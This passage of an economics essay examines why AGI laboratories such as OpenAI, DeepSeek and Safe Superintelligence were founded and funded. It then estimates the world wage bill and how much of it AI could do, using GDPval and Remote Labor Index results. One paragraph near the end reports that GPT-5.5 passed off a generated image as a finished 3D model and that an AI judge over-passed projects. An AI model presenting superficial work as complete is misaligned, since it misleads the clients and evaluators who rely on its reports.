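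A founder can sincerely believe in a mission and also recruit with it. But as long as good researchers want to work for the benefit of humanity, a laboratory has a reason to say that this is its purpose, whatever its founders think. Public statements of purpose are therefore better evidence of what researchers want to hear than of why a company exists.

### The ten-billion-dollar problem

In June 2017 Sutskever reported that researchers had learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment. He thought this had made the smallest cluster of computers needed to compete 10 to 100 times larger. Previously, he said, an academic laboratory could compete with Google, because a large cluster could run many experiments at once but couldn't make any single one much larger. In July he asked for 5,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, in place of the 600 OpenAI had. He estimated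 that the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion.

OpenAI could not have raised that much from donations. In 2015 Musk wanted it to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. Company figures reported by Fortune (2024) show how little it actually collected as a nonprofit: Musk gave under $45 million, and all the other donors together gave a little over $90 million.

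OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes Brockman's private notes on a November 2017 conversation with Musk. Musk expected donors to "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure, but said he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week. Two months later, Brockman told Musk that the people he and Sutskever had approached had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". Since the people and the project were the same, the prospect of a return explains the difference.

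According to OpenAI (2024), the founders, including Musk, agreed in the summer of 2017 that the next step was to create a for-profit company, but then disagreed over who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever replied by email that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that Musk's terms could create one. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had neglected control because they thought their own shares were good enough. Musk left the board in 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019.

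Brockman's journal is the most direct evidence of a wish to get rich. Fortune (2026) quotes an entry from September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and a later one, "It would be nice to be making the billions". Under oath, he called this a secondary motive that "definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that he testified in court that his stake was worth almost $30 billion by May 2026.

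A private journal is about as candid as such evidence gets, because its author has nobody to persuade. Brockman also expressed scruples in his, writing that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to turn the nonprofit into a company without Musk, and that he and Sutskever would rather stay a nonprofit than join Tesla. But "secondary" is his own ranking, and he gave it in a case where admitting to more would have hurt him. Each side has also published the passages that suit it. Musk runs a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI was defending itself in court.

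OpenAI's founders did not all have the same stake. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had no shares in the company and never had, so by then he wasn't seeking a larger shareholding. He may have wanted influence, or simply to see AGI built.

These emails rarely give curiosity as a reason for starting OpenAI. Sutskever plainly enjoyed the science, and called it "magical" that AI systems could learn by competing against one another. But when the founders argued about OpenAI's purpose, they argued about who would control AGI. The phrase "profit rather than curiosity" omits this concern about control.

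### DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a better example of curiosity. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that reportedly managed $8 billion when Fortune (2025) profiled him. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and it set up DeepSeek a month later. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an article in the Chinese business press, reported that the new organisation wanted to investigate the mysteries of AGI as well as replicate ChatGPT.

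Liang gave another interview in July 2024, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated. He complained that for 30 years Chinese companies had emphasised making money and ignored innovation, which also needs curiosity and creativity. DeepSeek's conduct was fairly consistent with this view. It concentrated on new model designs, which cut running costs so much that they set off a price war among Chinese developers. It also released its models' weights, which a company trying to maximise its income might have kept private. However, open release can help a laboratory recruit, as Sutskever had noted, and low prices can win customers.

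DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer and took no outside investment for three years, until it closed a round of more than $7 billion in June 2026. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the top outside backers, and that Liang put in a controlling share himself. The newsletter The Low Down puts Liang's contribution at 40% of 50 billion yuan, which leaves 30 billion yuan from other investors.

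Liang repeatedly told these investors that he was still committed to AGI, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. A purported transcript of his meeting with them later circulated online. In the translation given by the blog post *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026), Liang describes the company's purpose as "something beyond money" and says the pursuit of commercial gain had not shaped its vision.

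In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists prominent Chinese technology investors and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among the backers.

These rounds don't prove that Liang's motives have changed. A founder who cared only about money would probably have brought in investors much earlier, and one who wanted freedom to do research would try to keep control, as Liang has. But his hedge fund was no longer enough to pay for the work. Most of the people who now pay for it did not found DeepSeek, and they may well expect to get their money back.

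Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The company said it would make only one product, a safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that its business model would protect its research from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 investors had valued it at $32 billion, although it had nothing to sell.

A company like this is clearly not pursuing short-term revenue. It is weaker evidence against the profit motive in general, because investors who buy shares at such a price usually hope to sell them for more one day. Sutskever may want to solve a scientific problem while his investors want a very large return on the solution, and the longer they have to wait, the larger the return they have to expect.

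### National power

National power is a third possible motive. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. The plan called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and its intended uses included agriculture, manufacturing, homeland security and surveillance. Because it covers AI as a whole, the plan is evidence of a national ambition to lead in AI but doesn't show that China had a programme to build AGI.

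The foreign government's plan gave people who were trying to build AGI an argument for going commercial. Musk forwarded a news article about it to Brockman and Sutskever and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought it might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company making AI and hardware in 2018, and turn into a "government project" at some unknown date.

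Fitzgerald and colleagues found little sign in 2020 that governments were pursuing AGI themselves. Nine of the 72 projects had identifiable military connections, mostly grants for basic research, and only two, both in China, belonged entirely to a government. The survey relied on public sources, so it would have missed any secret programme. Some governments have since become more interested, and the American commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI openly stated a strategic motive. The motive behind the state-backed money in DeepSeek is less clear, since a state investor may want influence, a secure supply of technology or an ordinary return.

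### Who can afford to continue

Founders and funders can agree to a deal for different reasons. In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, told him that four or five large companies were interested in investing, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. They seemed willing "just for access reasons", presumably meaning early access to the technology. OpenAI wanted their money for computers. A year later Altman assured Musk that the first investors in the new company understood "that they should never expect a profit", although the terms allowed them to receive up to 100 times their investment.

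A rich parent company can be more patient than investors. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, estimated in 2018 that DeepMind had cost about $250 million to operate in 2016, not counting computing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $20 billion that year, so it could afford DeepMind even if the laboratory had no revenue. Karpathy thought OpenAI had no comparable source of money. He considered turning OpenAI into a company, but warned that building a product would distract from research and that investors might push the company "in the wrong directions".

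The high cost of research also affects which projects survive. Imagine that 20 laboratories set out to build AGI, 15 of them out of curiosity or public spirit and five to make money. While an important experiment costs $1 million, they can all keep going. Then the price rises to $1 billion. Of the 15 idealistic laboratories, two find a rich sponsor, three turn themselves into companies that investors will fund, and ten give up. All five commercial laboratories raise the money, so ten laboratories remain, and eight of them depend on investors who expect a return. Someone who studied only these ten could overestimate how many laboratories were founded to make money, because most of those founded for other reasons have run out of money.

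The actual history is less tidy but similar. OpenAI began as a charity and later turned to investors, while Google backed DeepMind. A hedge fund backed DeepSeek, which then needed investors as well. Two of the four largest projects in the 2020 survey, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic efforts based in Lausanne, and neither became a leading developer of AI models.

This selection argument still supports much of the claim about profit, even if everyone's stated motives are true. Whether Sutskever or Liang started out of curiosity matters little if neither can train the next model without billions of dollars of other people's money.

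The selection argument has two gaps. A sponsor with enough money can ignore the market for years, as Liang did, and a government could do so for longer. The pressure would also ease if leading research became cheap again, because curious people could then afford to do it on their own. DeepSeek looked like the best hope of that when its efficient designs started a price war, but it has since raised more than $20 billion in about five months.

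## What the world pays for human work

People who finance AGI developers are betting partly on the size of the market for human work, which Barnett and colleagues estimate at around $60 trillion a year. Anyone can check that figure by multiplying world GDP by the labour share, both of which are official statistics.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates world GDP. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the world produced $118.2 trillion of goods and services in 2025, converting each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates the labour share. It gave a figure of 52.6% for 2025 in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The wage bill for 2025 was therefore

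$118.2 trillion × 52.6% = $62.2 trillion

The ILO counts 3.6 billion workers, so this comes to about $17,000 each.

The figure for 2026 will be higher. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports that the IMF's October forecast for world GDP in 2026 is just over $128 trillion. If the labour share hasn't changed, the wage bill is now about $67 trillion. Most of the increase comes from prices and exchange rates rather than extra work. In April the IMF expected world output to grow by 6.9% in dollars in 2026, but by only 2.6% with those effects removed. When the dollar falls, a salary in euros is worth more dollars, so the wage bill rises even if nobody works longer or gets a pay rise.

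Barnett and colleagues published their estimate of $60 trillion in April 2025. World GDP in 2024 was $111.6 trillion, and the ILO's estimate of the labour share at the time was 52.3%, according to the newspaper Business Recorder. Multiplying these gives $58.4 trillion, so $60 trillion was a good round number then, but it is now about a tenth too low.

Fortune reported that social media users responded to the announcement by ridiculing Tamay Besiroglu, one of the three founders, for wanting to replace human workers, and by questioning the integrity of Epoch AI, which he had co-founded. These objections to the project don't affect the arithmetic. The founders wrote that AI models were too unreliable and too poor at long tasks to capture most of this value, and they planned to sell training data to fix this. They expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work and not from "geniuses in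 a data center", which explains why they counted everyone's pay instead of only that of, for example, scientists.

### The American figure

Barnett and colleagues also wrote that American workers are paid around $18 trillion a year, but did not explain how they got this number. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*, citing TechCrunch, says only that Besiroglu added up all the wages people earn.

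The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's national accounts, publishes the main components. In round numbers, they were as follows in 2024:

| United States, 2024 | Trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 12.5 |
| Employers' contributions to pensions, health insurance and social insurance | 2.5 |
| Compensation of employees | 15 |
| Income of self-employed business owners | 2 |
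| Total | 17 |

Even the total, which treats everything the self-employed earn as pay for their work, is $1 trillion short of Mechanize's figure, a difference of only about 6%. Pay had risen a little by the spring of 2025, which would close some of the gap. The founders may also have started from a round labour share instead of data on pay, since 60% of a $30 trillion economy is $18 trillion.

The word "paid" could cause a bigger misunderstanding. American employees received about $12.5 trillion in wages and salaries, before income tax, and a reader who takes "paid" to mean only this will find $18 trillion much too high. It makes sense to include the other $2.5 trillion in an argument about replacing workers, because a firm that replaces a clerk also stops paying for the clerk's health insurance.

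The labour share in the ILO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) leaves out payroll taxes, such as the one that Australian states charge on a firm's total wages. (Americans also call their Social Security contributions a payroll tax, but these count as social insurance, so they are included.) The wage bill therefore slightly understates what employers would save by having no employees. It also leaves out the costs of recruitment and workspace.

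### The self-employed and other uncertainties

Nearly half of the world's workers are self-employed, so what they earn for their work doesn't appear on any payroll. Statisticians have to estimate how much of these workers' income counts as pay.

The ILO uses household surveys to estimate how much self-employed people earn from their work relative to employees, taking account of their industry, occupation, education and age. In a technical note on women's earnings, the World Inequality Lab (2025), a research group in Paris, simply counts 70% of all self-employment income as labour income. Under this rule, $7,000 of a shopkeeper's $10,000 annual income counts as labour income, whether the shop is a market stall or a jeweller's.

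If the self-employed received a tenth of world GDP, or $11.8 trillion, the 70% rule would add $8.3 trillion of this to the wage bill. Counting all of it would add another $3.5 trillion. In the United States, where relatively few people work for themselves, the same choice changes the total by only $0.6 trillion.

Some of this income isn't money. The ILO's definition of self-employment treats what people produce and consume themselves as part of their profits, so a farming family's income includes the rice it grows and eats. A company selling AI would find it hard to charge for replacing that work. But GDP misses some of the informal economy, where many people work for cash, so the estimated wage bill is too low.

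The worldwide labour share also relies heavily on modelling. When the ILO last updated its metadata, in August 2024, it had publishable figures for 91 countries and territories. It uses statistical regressions to estimate the missing countries before calculating the global figure. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) includes a copy of the series that runs to 2025 but is labelled as estimates from May 2025, so its 2025 value must be partly a projection.

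Even so, an error in the labour share would have to be large to change the estimate much, because each percentage point is worth only $1.2 trillion. The share also moves slowly. The ILO's *WESO September 2024 Update* (2024) found that it fell by 1.2 points in both Africa and the Americas between 2019 and 2024, and by 0.2 points in Asia and the Pacific. World GDP in dollars, by contrast, rose by about a quarter over the same five years.

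The labour share is lower than the 65% that Sytsma used for advanced economies because some of GDP goes to governments. Simple models divide all output between workers and owners of capital, but GDP, as defined in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, also includes taxes on products, such as sales tax. Applying 65% to world GDP would give a wage bill of $77 trillion, about $15 trillion too much.

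### Exchange rates, and rich and poor countries

Market exchange rates understate how much people in poor countries can buy, because rent, food and haircuts cost less there. Economists often correct for this with purchasing power parity (PPP), which values the same goods at the same price everywhere. The IMF puts world GDP in 2025 at $210.3 trillion in PPP terms, which would make the wage bill $110.6 trillion.

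Market exchange rates are better than PPP for estimating what employers might pay for a machine, though PPP is the better measure of workers' living standards. Suppose a clerk in India earns $4,000 a year at the market exchange rate, and prices there are a quarter of American ones. The clerk earns $16,000 at PPP, but an employer who replaced the clerk would save only $4,000. A developer that buys its chips in dollars would have to cover its costs out of that $4,000.

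However, the 52.6% labour share probably relies on PPP. The ILO calculates it by dividing the total labour income of all countries by their combined GDP, so it has to convert every country's income into the same currency. It also says that the fall in the labour share from 53.0% in 2015 to 52.6% in 2025 cost the average worker $196 a year at PPP. Allowing for rounding, the share fell by between 0.3 and 0.5 points. With 3.6 billion workers, that comes to between $98 and $164 each in a $118.2 trillion economy, which is too little, and between $175 and $292 in a $210.3 trillion economy, which fits the ILO's figure.

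An earlier ILO estimate suggests the same. Hürriyet Daily News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income* reports that a fall of 1.6 percentage points in labour's share since 2004 cost workers $2.4 trillion in 2024. This implies a world GDP of about $150 trillion, which is far above the $111.6 trillion at market rates but plausible at PPP in the prices of a few years earlier.

This affects the wage bill because PPP gives poorer countries more weight, and the IMF's growth figures reveal how much more. World growth is an average of growth in advanced economies and in the rest of the world, weighted by their size. In 2025 the advanced economies grew by 1.9% and the others by 4.4%. The world as a whole grew by 2.9% using market exchange rates, so if s is the advanced economies' share of world output,

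1.9s + 4.4(1 − s) = 2.9

which gives s = 60%. With PPP weights, world growth was 3.4%, and s is only 40%.

If the labour share is the same in rich and poor countries, none of this changes the result. If the share is ten points higher in the advanced economies, raising their weight from 40% to 60% adds two points to the world's labour share, and the wage bill becomes $64.5 trillion. Some gap seems likely, because the American figures above imply a labour share of about 58% and the ILO puts the share in the least developed countries below the world average. A fair range for 2025 is therefore about $62 trillion to $65 trillion.

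Using the same weights and assuming equal labour shares, employers in advanced economies pay roughly $37 trillion of the $62 trillion, and employers elsewhere pay $25 trillion. Advanced economies have about a seventh of the world's people. If they also have a seventh of its workers, the average worker there costs more than $70,000 a year, compared with about $8,000 elsewhere. A machine that did the work of an average employee for $10,000 a year would therefore cost far less than the employee in Germany, but more than the employee in much of the world.

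Pay is also very unequal among individuals. DevelopmentAid's *Just 10 percent of workers receive nearly half of global pay* describes an older ILO dataset covering 189 countries, in which the best-paid tenth of workers earned almost as much as everyone else combined. If that still holds, a system that could do the jobs of the best-paid 360 million or so workers, but not those of the other 3.2 billion, would address nearly half the wage bill. The best-paid jobs may also be the hardest to automate.

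### Unpaid work

None of these totals includes cooking, cleaning or looking after one's own children and parents. In 2018 the ILO estimated that people spend 16.4 billion hours a day on unpaid care and housework, the equivalent of two billion people working eight hours a day. Women do about three quarters of it. At the minimum wage, this work would be worth 9% of world GDP, or $11 trillion in 2011 PPP dollars.

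At nine per cent of GDP, unpaid work would be worth $10.6 trillion in 2025, which would increase the wage bill by about a sixth. This valuation is low. Unpaid work takes 16.4 billion hours a day, or about 6 trillion hours a year, so it would be valued at less than $2 an hour. If the 3.6 billion people in paid work each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would work 7.2 trillion hours in total and earn an average of $8.60 an hour at market exchange rates. At that rate, unpaid work would be worth about $52 trillion, nearly as much as all paid work.

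Neither price is obviously right. A parent hiring a nanny would pay the local rate, which is usually more than $2 and, in poor countries, often less than $8.60. Many parents would also refuse to hand over some of this work at any price.

Nobody currently pays for this work, and that matters more for the argument about incentives. A firm that replaces a clerk can use the clerk's salary to pay for the machine, but a family that buys a robot to do the laundry must find the money elsewhere. Families do buy washing machines, so unpaid work is a real market. Its size depends on what households can afford, which can't be measured by multiplying hours by a wage.

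### Work at a computer and physical work

An AGI limited to cognitive tasks would compete mainly for the pay of people who work at a computer, which national accounts don't report separately. A useful substitute is the pay for jobs that can be done entirely from home, which the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated for the United States early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They used survey data to rule out occupations in which most people worked outdoors, operated vehicles or machinery, or dealt directly with the public, among other things. The remaining 37% of jobs earned 46% of all wages, because office work tends to pay well. When they applied the same classification to other countries, they found that more than 40% of jobs could be done from home in Sweden and Britain, but less than 25% in Mexico and Turkey.

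To extend this to the world, we can assume that jobs people could do from home account for 46% of pay in all advanced economies and 25% elsewhere. The 25% is a guess based on the smaller share of such jobs in poorer countries.

| Trillions of dollars, 2025 | Advanced economies | Rest of the world | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs people could do from home | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Other jobs | 20 | 19 | 39 |
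| Wage bill | 37 | 25 | 62 |

By this estimate, software without a body could compete for work that pays about $23 trillion a year, or 38% of the wage bill. Nearly three quarters of that is in the advanced economies. Changing the guess about poorer countries by five percentage points moves the total by only $1.2 trillion.

Whether a job can be done from home is an imperfect test of whether software could do it. Dingel and Neiman counted most teachers as able to work remotely, and teachers did so during the pandemic, but many parents concluded that young children need an adult in the room. The test also excludes doctors and site managers because they have to turn up in person, yet they spend hours on records, orders and schedules. Software could do that work even if it could never examine a patient. It could also direct the people who do the physical work, so that less experienced, cheaper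 workers could do jobs that now require an expert.

The remaining $39 trillion is the pay of farm workers, builders, drivers, cooks, nurses and everyone else whose job has to be done in a particular place. Restrepo's definition of AGI includes their work, but someone would have to build the machines to do it, and a fruit-picking robot in a low-wage country would have to compete with people who earn a few thousand dollars a year. Barnett and colleagues' $60 trillion includes all of this pay, although Mechanize's simulated workplaces are for jobs that people do on a computer.

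### A year's pay and a lifetime's

The wage bill is a flow, an amount paid each year. Economists also estimate human capital, the value today of everything people will earn in the future. This number is much larger, and it is a stock, like the value of a house as opposed to a year's rent.

Future pay is worth less than the same amount today, because someone who has the money now can invest it. If a worker earns w a year for the next n years, and money invested elsewhere would earn a return of r, those earnings are worth

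V = w × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

A clerk who earns $50,000 a year for another 30 years will receive $1.5 million in total. How much those wages are worth today depends heavily on the discount rate, r. They are worth about $865,000 at 4% and $563,000 at 8%.

The World Bank makes a more elaborate version of this calculation for most of the world, allowing for people's age, education and chance of dying before they retire. *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2021* put the world's total wealth in 2018 at about $1,150 trillion. Human capital made up 64% of that, or some $740 trillion, and buildings, machines, farmland, forests and minerals made up most of the rest. If labour's share of income was 53%, that year's wage bill was $46 trillion, and human capital was worth about 16 years of pay.

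The wage bill is an annual flow, so it is comparable to a company's annual revenue. People sometimes compare it with the market value of AI companies, but market value is a stock that reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Human capital is closer to market value.

Even human capital doesn't cover all future earnings, because the World Bank counts only people who are already of working age. The owner of a machine could keep earning from it after today's workers had retired. If the wage bill stayed at $62.2 trillion forever, it would be worth about $1,600 trillion at a return of 4%. If it instead grew by 2% a year, it would be worth about $3,100 trillion at the same return. These values depend almost entirely on the assumed rates of return and growth, so they are very weak evidence about human work.

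### Wages and scarcity

All these estimates value work at current earnings, which depend on how scarce workers are as well as how useful their work is. Conference interpreters earn more than hotel porters largely because few people can listen in one language while speaking another. If a million more people learned to do this, interpreters would earn less, even though their work would be just as useful to delegates.

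AGI would have this effect on every occupation at once, because a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Such an increase in the supply of labour would push wages below the levels used in the calculation, which is one reason the wage bill is not a forecast of anyone's revenue. The $62 trillion is what employers pay for human work when they have to hire people to do it.

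## How much of that work AI could do

The wage bill includes pay for a lot of work that no machine can do yet. Researchers estimate the addressable share, the part that AI could take on at a given time and cost, in three main ways: rating the tasks in job descriptions, testing AI on work that people have been paid to do, and tracking what happens to jobs as firms adopt AI. Their estimates for the United States range from more than half of all working hours to less than 1% of pay.

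### Rating tasks on paper

Most exposure ratings start with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation down into tasks. Dingel and Neiman used the same database in 2020 for their estimate of the jobs that people could do from home. A rater gives every task a score for how far AI could do it or speed it up, and a weighted average of these becomes the score for the occupation:

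E = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s is a task's score, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight in the job. The weights add up to 1.

The best-known ratings for language models are those of Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. For some tasks a chatbot was enough. For others, somebody would have to build extra software around the model, for instance to let it search a company's records. An invented claims clerk at an insurance company shows how this works:

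| Task | Weight in the job | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to customers | 30% | Exposed with a chatbot alone |
| Checking claims against the company's records | 50% | Exposed with extra software |
| Inspecting damaged cars | 20% | Not exposed |

This job scores 30% if the clerk has only a chatbot and 80% if the extra software exists. Eloundou and colleagues also calculated an intermediate score that gives half credit for tasks needing extra software, which would be 55% here.

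None of these figures is the share of the job that AI could do by itself. If the clerk's job scores 80%, the weights match the clerk's hours, and AI exactly halves the time for every exposed task, the employer saves 40% of the clerk's hours.

Estimates also depend on how tasks are weighted. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) used a language model to label tasks as digital or not, and weighted each task by O*NET's ratings of its relevance, importance and frequency. A rare but vital task, such as landing a plane with a failed engine, can therefore count for more than its share of working time.

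In the 2024 *Science* version of their paper, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a simple chatbot would affect more than half the tasks in just 1.8% of American jobs. The figure rose to about 46% when they included existing software and software that developers were likely to write. Almost all the exposure depended on a guess about future products. That guess has held up fairly well, since developers have built many of these products, including the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic now sell. The ratings are a weaker point, because they came partly from GPT-4 and partly from people who had experience judging AI output but mostly hadn't done the jobs in question.

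For *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), the ILO surveyed 1,640 people in Poland about tasks in their own line of work, then used experts and a language model to extend the ratings to other occupations. It estimated that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI. The share is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. Only 3.3% of the world's workers, many of them clerks, are in the highest category, where nearly every task has a high score.

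If 3.3% of the world's 3.6 billion workers earned the average of $17,000 a year, their pay would come to $2 trillion. The true amount is probably higher, because highly exposed jobs are more common in rich countries.

The consultancy McKinsey reached a much larger number by counting hours. *Agents, robots, and us* (2025), from its research institute, estimated that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up 57% of American working hours, with software agents doing 44 points of this and robots the other 13. If those hours pay the average wage, they account for $9.7 trillion of the $17 trillion American employers pay in wages each year.

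Much of the difference between 57% and 3.3% arises because McKinsey counts hours of work and the ILO counts whole jobs. If AI could do half of every job, McKinsey would put automation potential at 50%, while the ILO would place hardly anyone in its highest category. Hours are the better measure for a company selling AI by the task, while whole jobs are more relevant to one hoping to replace employees. McKinsey describes its figure as technical potential, not a forecast that 57% of jobs will disappear. It also has a large business advising companies on AI, which is a reason to read its estimate carefully.

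### Subtracting the tasks that cost too much

Neither estimate accounts for whether using AI would save a firm money. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this question for computer vision, or AI that interprets images, in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They identified tasks that a vision system could do, asked people familiar with the work how accurate the system would have to be, and estimated the cost of building and running one that accurate. They then compared this cost with the wages the system would save.

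One of their examples is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their effort checking ingredients by eye. A camera that did the checking would save the bakery

5 × $48,000 × 6% = $14,400

a year, far less than the cost of developing and maintaining the system. The task is exposed, but only a foolish bakery would automate it.

Vision tasks made up about 1.6% of wages in the American economy outside farming. Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23% of that, or 0.4% of all wages, was worth automating. This share grows slowly as systems become cheaper. They calculated that even if costs halved every year, people would still be cheaper for some vision tasks in 2042.

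The bakery's main problem is its small scale. A chain with 100 bakeries of this size would save $1.44 million a year and could easily justify a system that cost $200,000 a year. A supplier could also build one system and rent it to thousands of bakeries. Language models already work this way, since the developer pays for training once and a customer can try the model on a new task within minutes. The 23% figure therefore probably understates the share of office tasks that would pass the same test.

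Cost still excludes some tasks that AI could do. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), a November newsletter article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A firm can use a cheaper model for these tasks if one is good enough. The addressable share of work therefore depends on the price of an adequate model, and a record score by the most expensive model may not make AI worth using for tasks worth a few dollars.

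### GDPval

Unlike ratings, which rely on someone's opinion of what AI could do, GDPval tests AI on economically valuable tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues, who built it at OpenAI, chose nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP, then the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of all American wages and salaries.

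Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design drawing. An expert would need seven hours on average to complete one.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes mentioned its own name and OpenAI's models often used dashes. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, which suggests that much of the judgment was a matter of taste.

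In the first results, from autumn 2025, graders thought the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 came second, which is some evidence that the test wasn't biased towards OpenAI's models. OpenAI later reported scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The 83% figure can't be applied to the full $3 trillion to conclude that AI could do $2.5 trillion of this work, because GDPval doesn't cover all the tasks in these occupations. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its weighted tasks were digital, so up to two fifths of an accountant's or nurse manager's weighted tasks could lie outside the test. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that involves talking to other people, proprietary software, personal data or much unwritten know-how. Kan and colleagues criticise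 GDPval for following each sector's share of GDP. They think a test of leading models should concentrate on fields where AI will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That may be right for tracking progress, but choosing occupations by their pay is better for estimating a share of the wage bill.

GDPval can also show how much a firm might save while keeping its experts. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who lets a model try the task, checks the result and does the work personally if it isn't good enough. With a single attempt, the expert's average time is

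T = r + (1 − p) × C

where r is the time needed to check the result, C is the time the expert would take alone, and p is the chance that the model's work is acceptable. If checking takes one hour and the task takes seven, a model that succeeds 47.6% of the time cuts the expert's average time to 4.7 hours. At 83% it falls to 2.2 hours. A perfect model would still leave the hour of checking, unless the firm trusted it enough to stop. If the model succeeds less than a seventh of the time, the expert would be better off ignoring it.

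### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that gives AI whole projects. Most of its 240 projects came from freelancers hired on Upwork to supply samples of work they had already done for pay. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects were much larger, including some that cost more than $10,000.

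The AI system receives the client's brief and input files and must deliver the finished project. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's.

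In October 2025 the best system managed 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The latest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are much better:

| Model | Share of projects completed to a client's standard |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced it with stronger versions, so the best score today is probably higher. Some of the improvement came from a better setup, which gave the three newest models up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI system that criticised drafts until they passed its review.

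GPT-5.2 matched experts in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. This is partly because GDPval has many documents and spreadsheets, which language models are good at, while the Remote Labor Index has many 3D models and videos. The projects' greater average length explains little on its own, because the Center for AI Safety found that AI models' success rate did not fall on projects that took people longer. Current AI models can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

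The standard for success is also stricter than in many office jobs, because the test counts a rough draft as a failure, whereas a manager can ask for revisions. Freelance clients often do the same. But Mazeika and colleagues also made the test easier in some respects by excluding projects that need physical work, contact with the client, or a long wait to see whether they succeeded. The 15.8% figure is therefore not clearly an upper or a lower limit for remote freelance work in general.

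The spending limits allow a rough version of Svanberg and colleagues' cost test. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it had used the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost

$150 ÷ 0.158 = $949

which is more than the $633 that the average freelancer charged. The same calculation for Opus 4.8, with a limit of $50, gives about $600. Actual spending was lower, since the organisers set the limits so that most projects would finish within them. A sensible client would also use AI only for the projects it was likely to complete. On the other hand, these figures leave out the cost of finding out which of the finished projects are any good.

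Checking AI's work can be expensive. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. Evaluators had to open the model in the right software to discover this. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead of people, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. A client who relied on such a judge would pay for many projects that human evaluators would reject.

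### Trying to automate one employer

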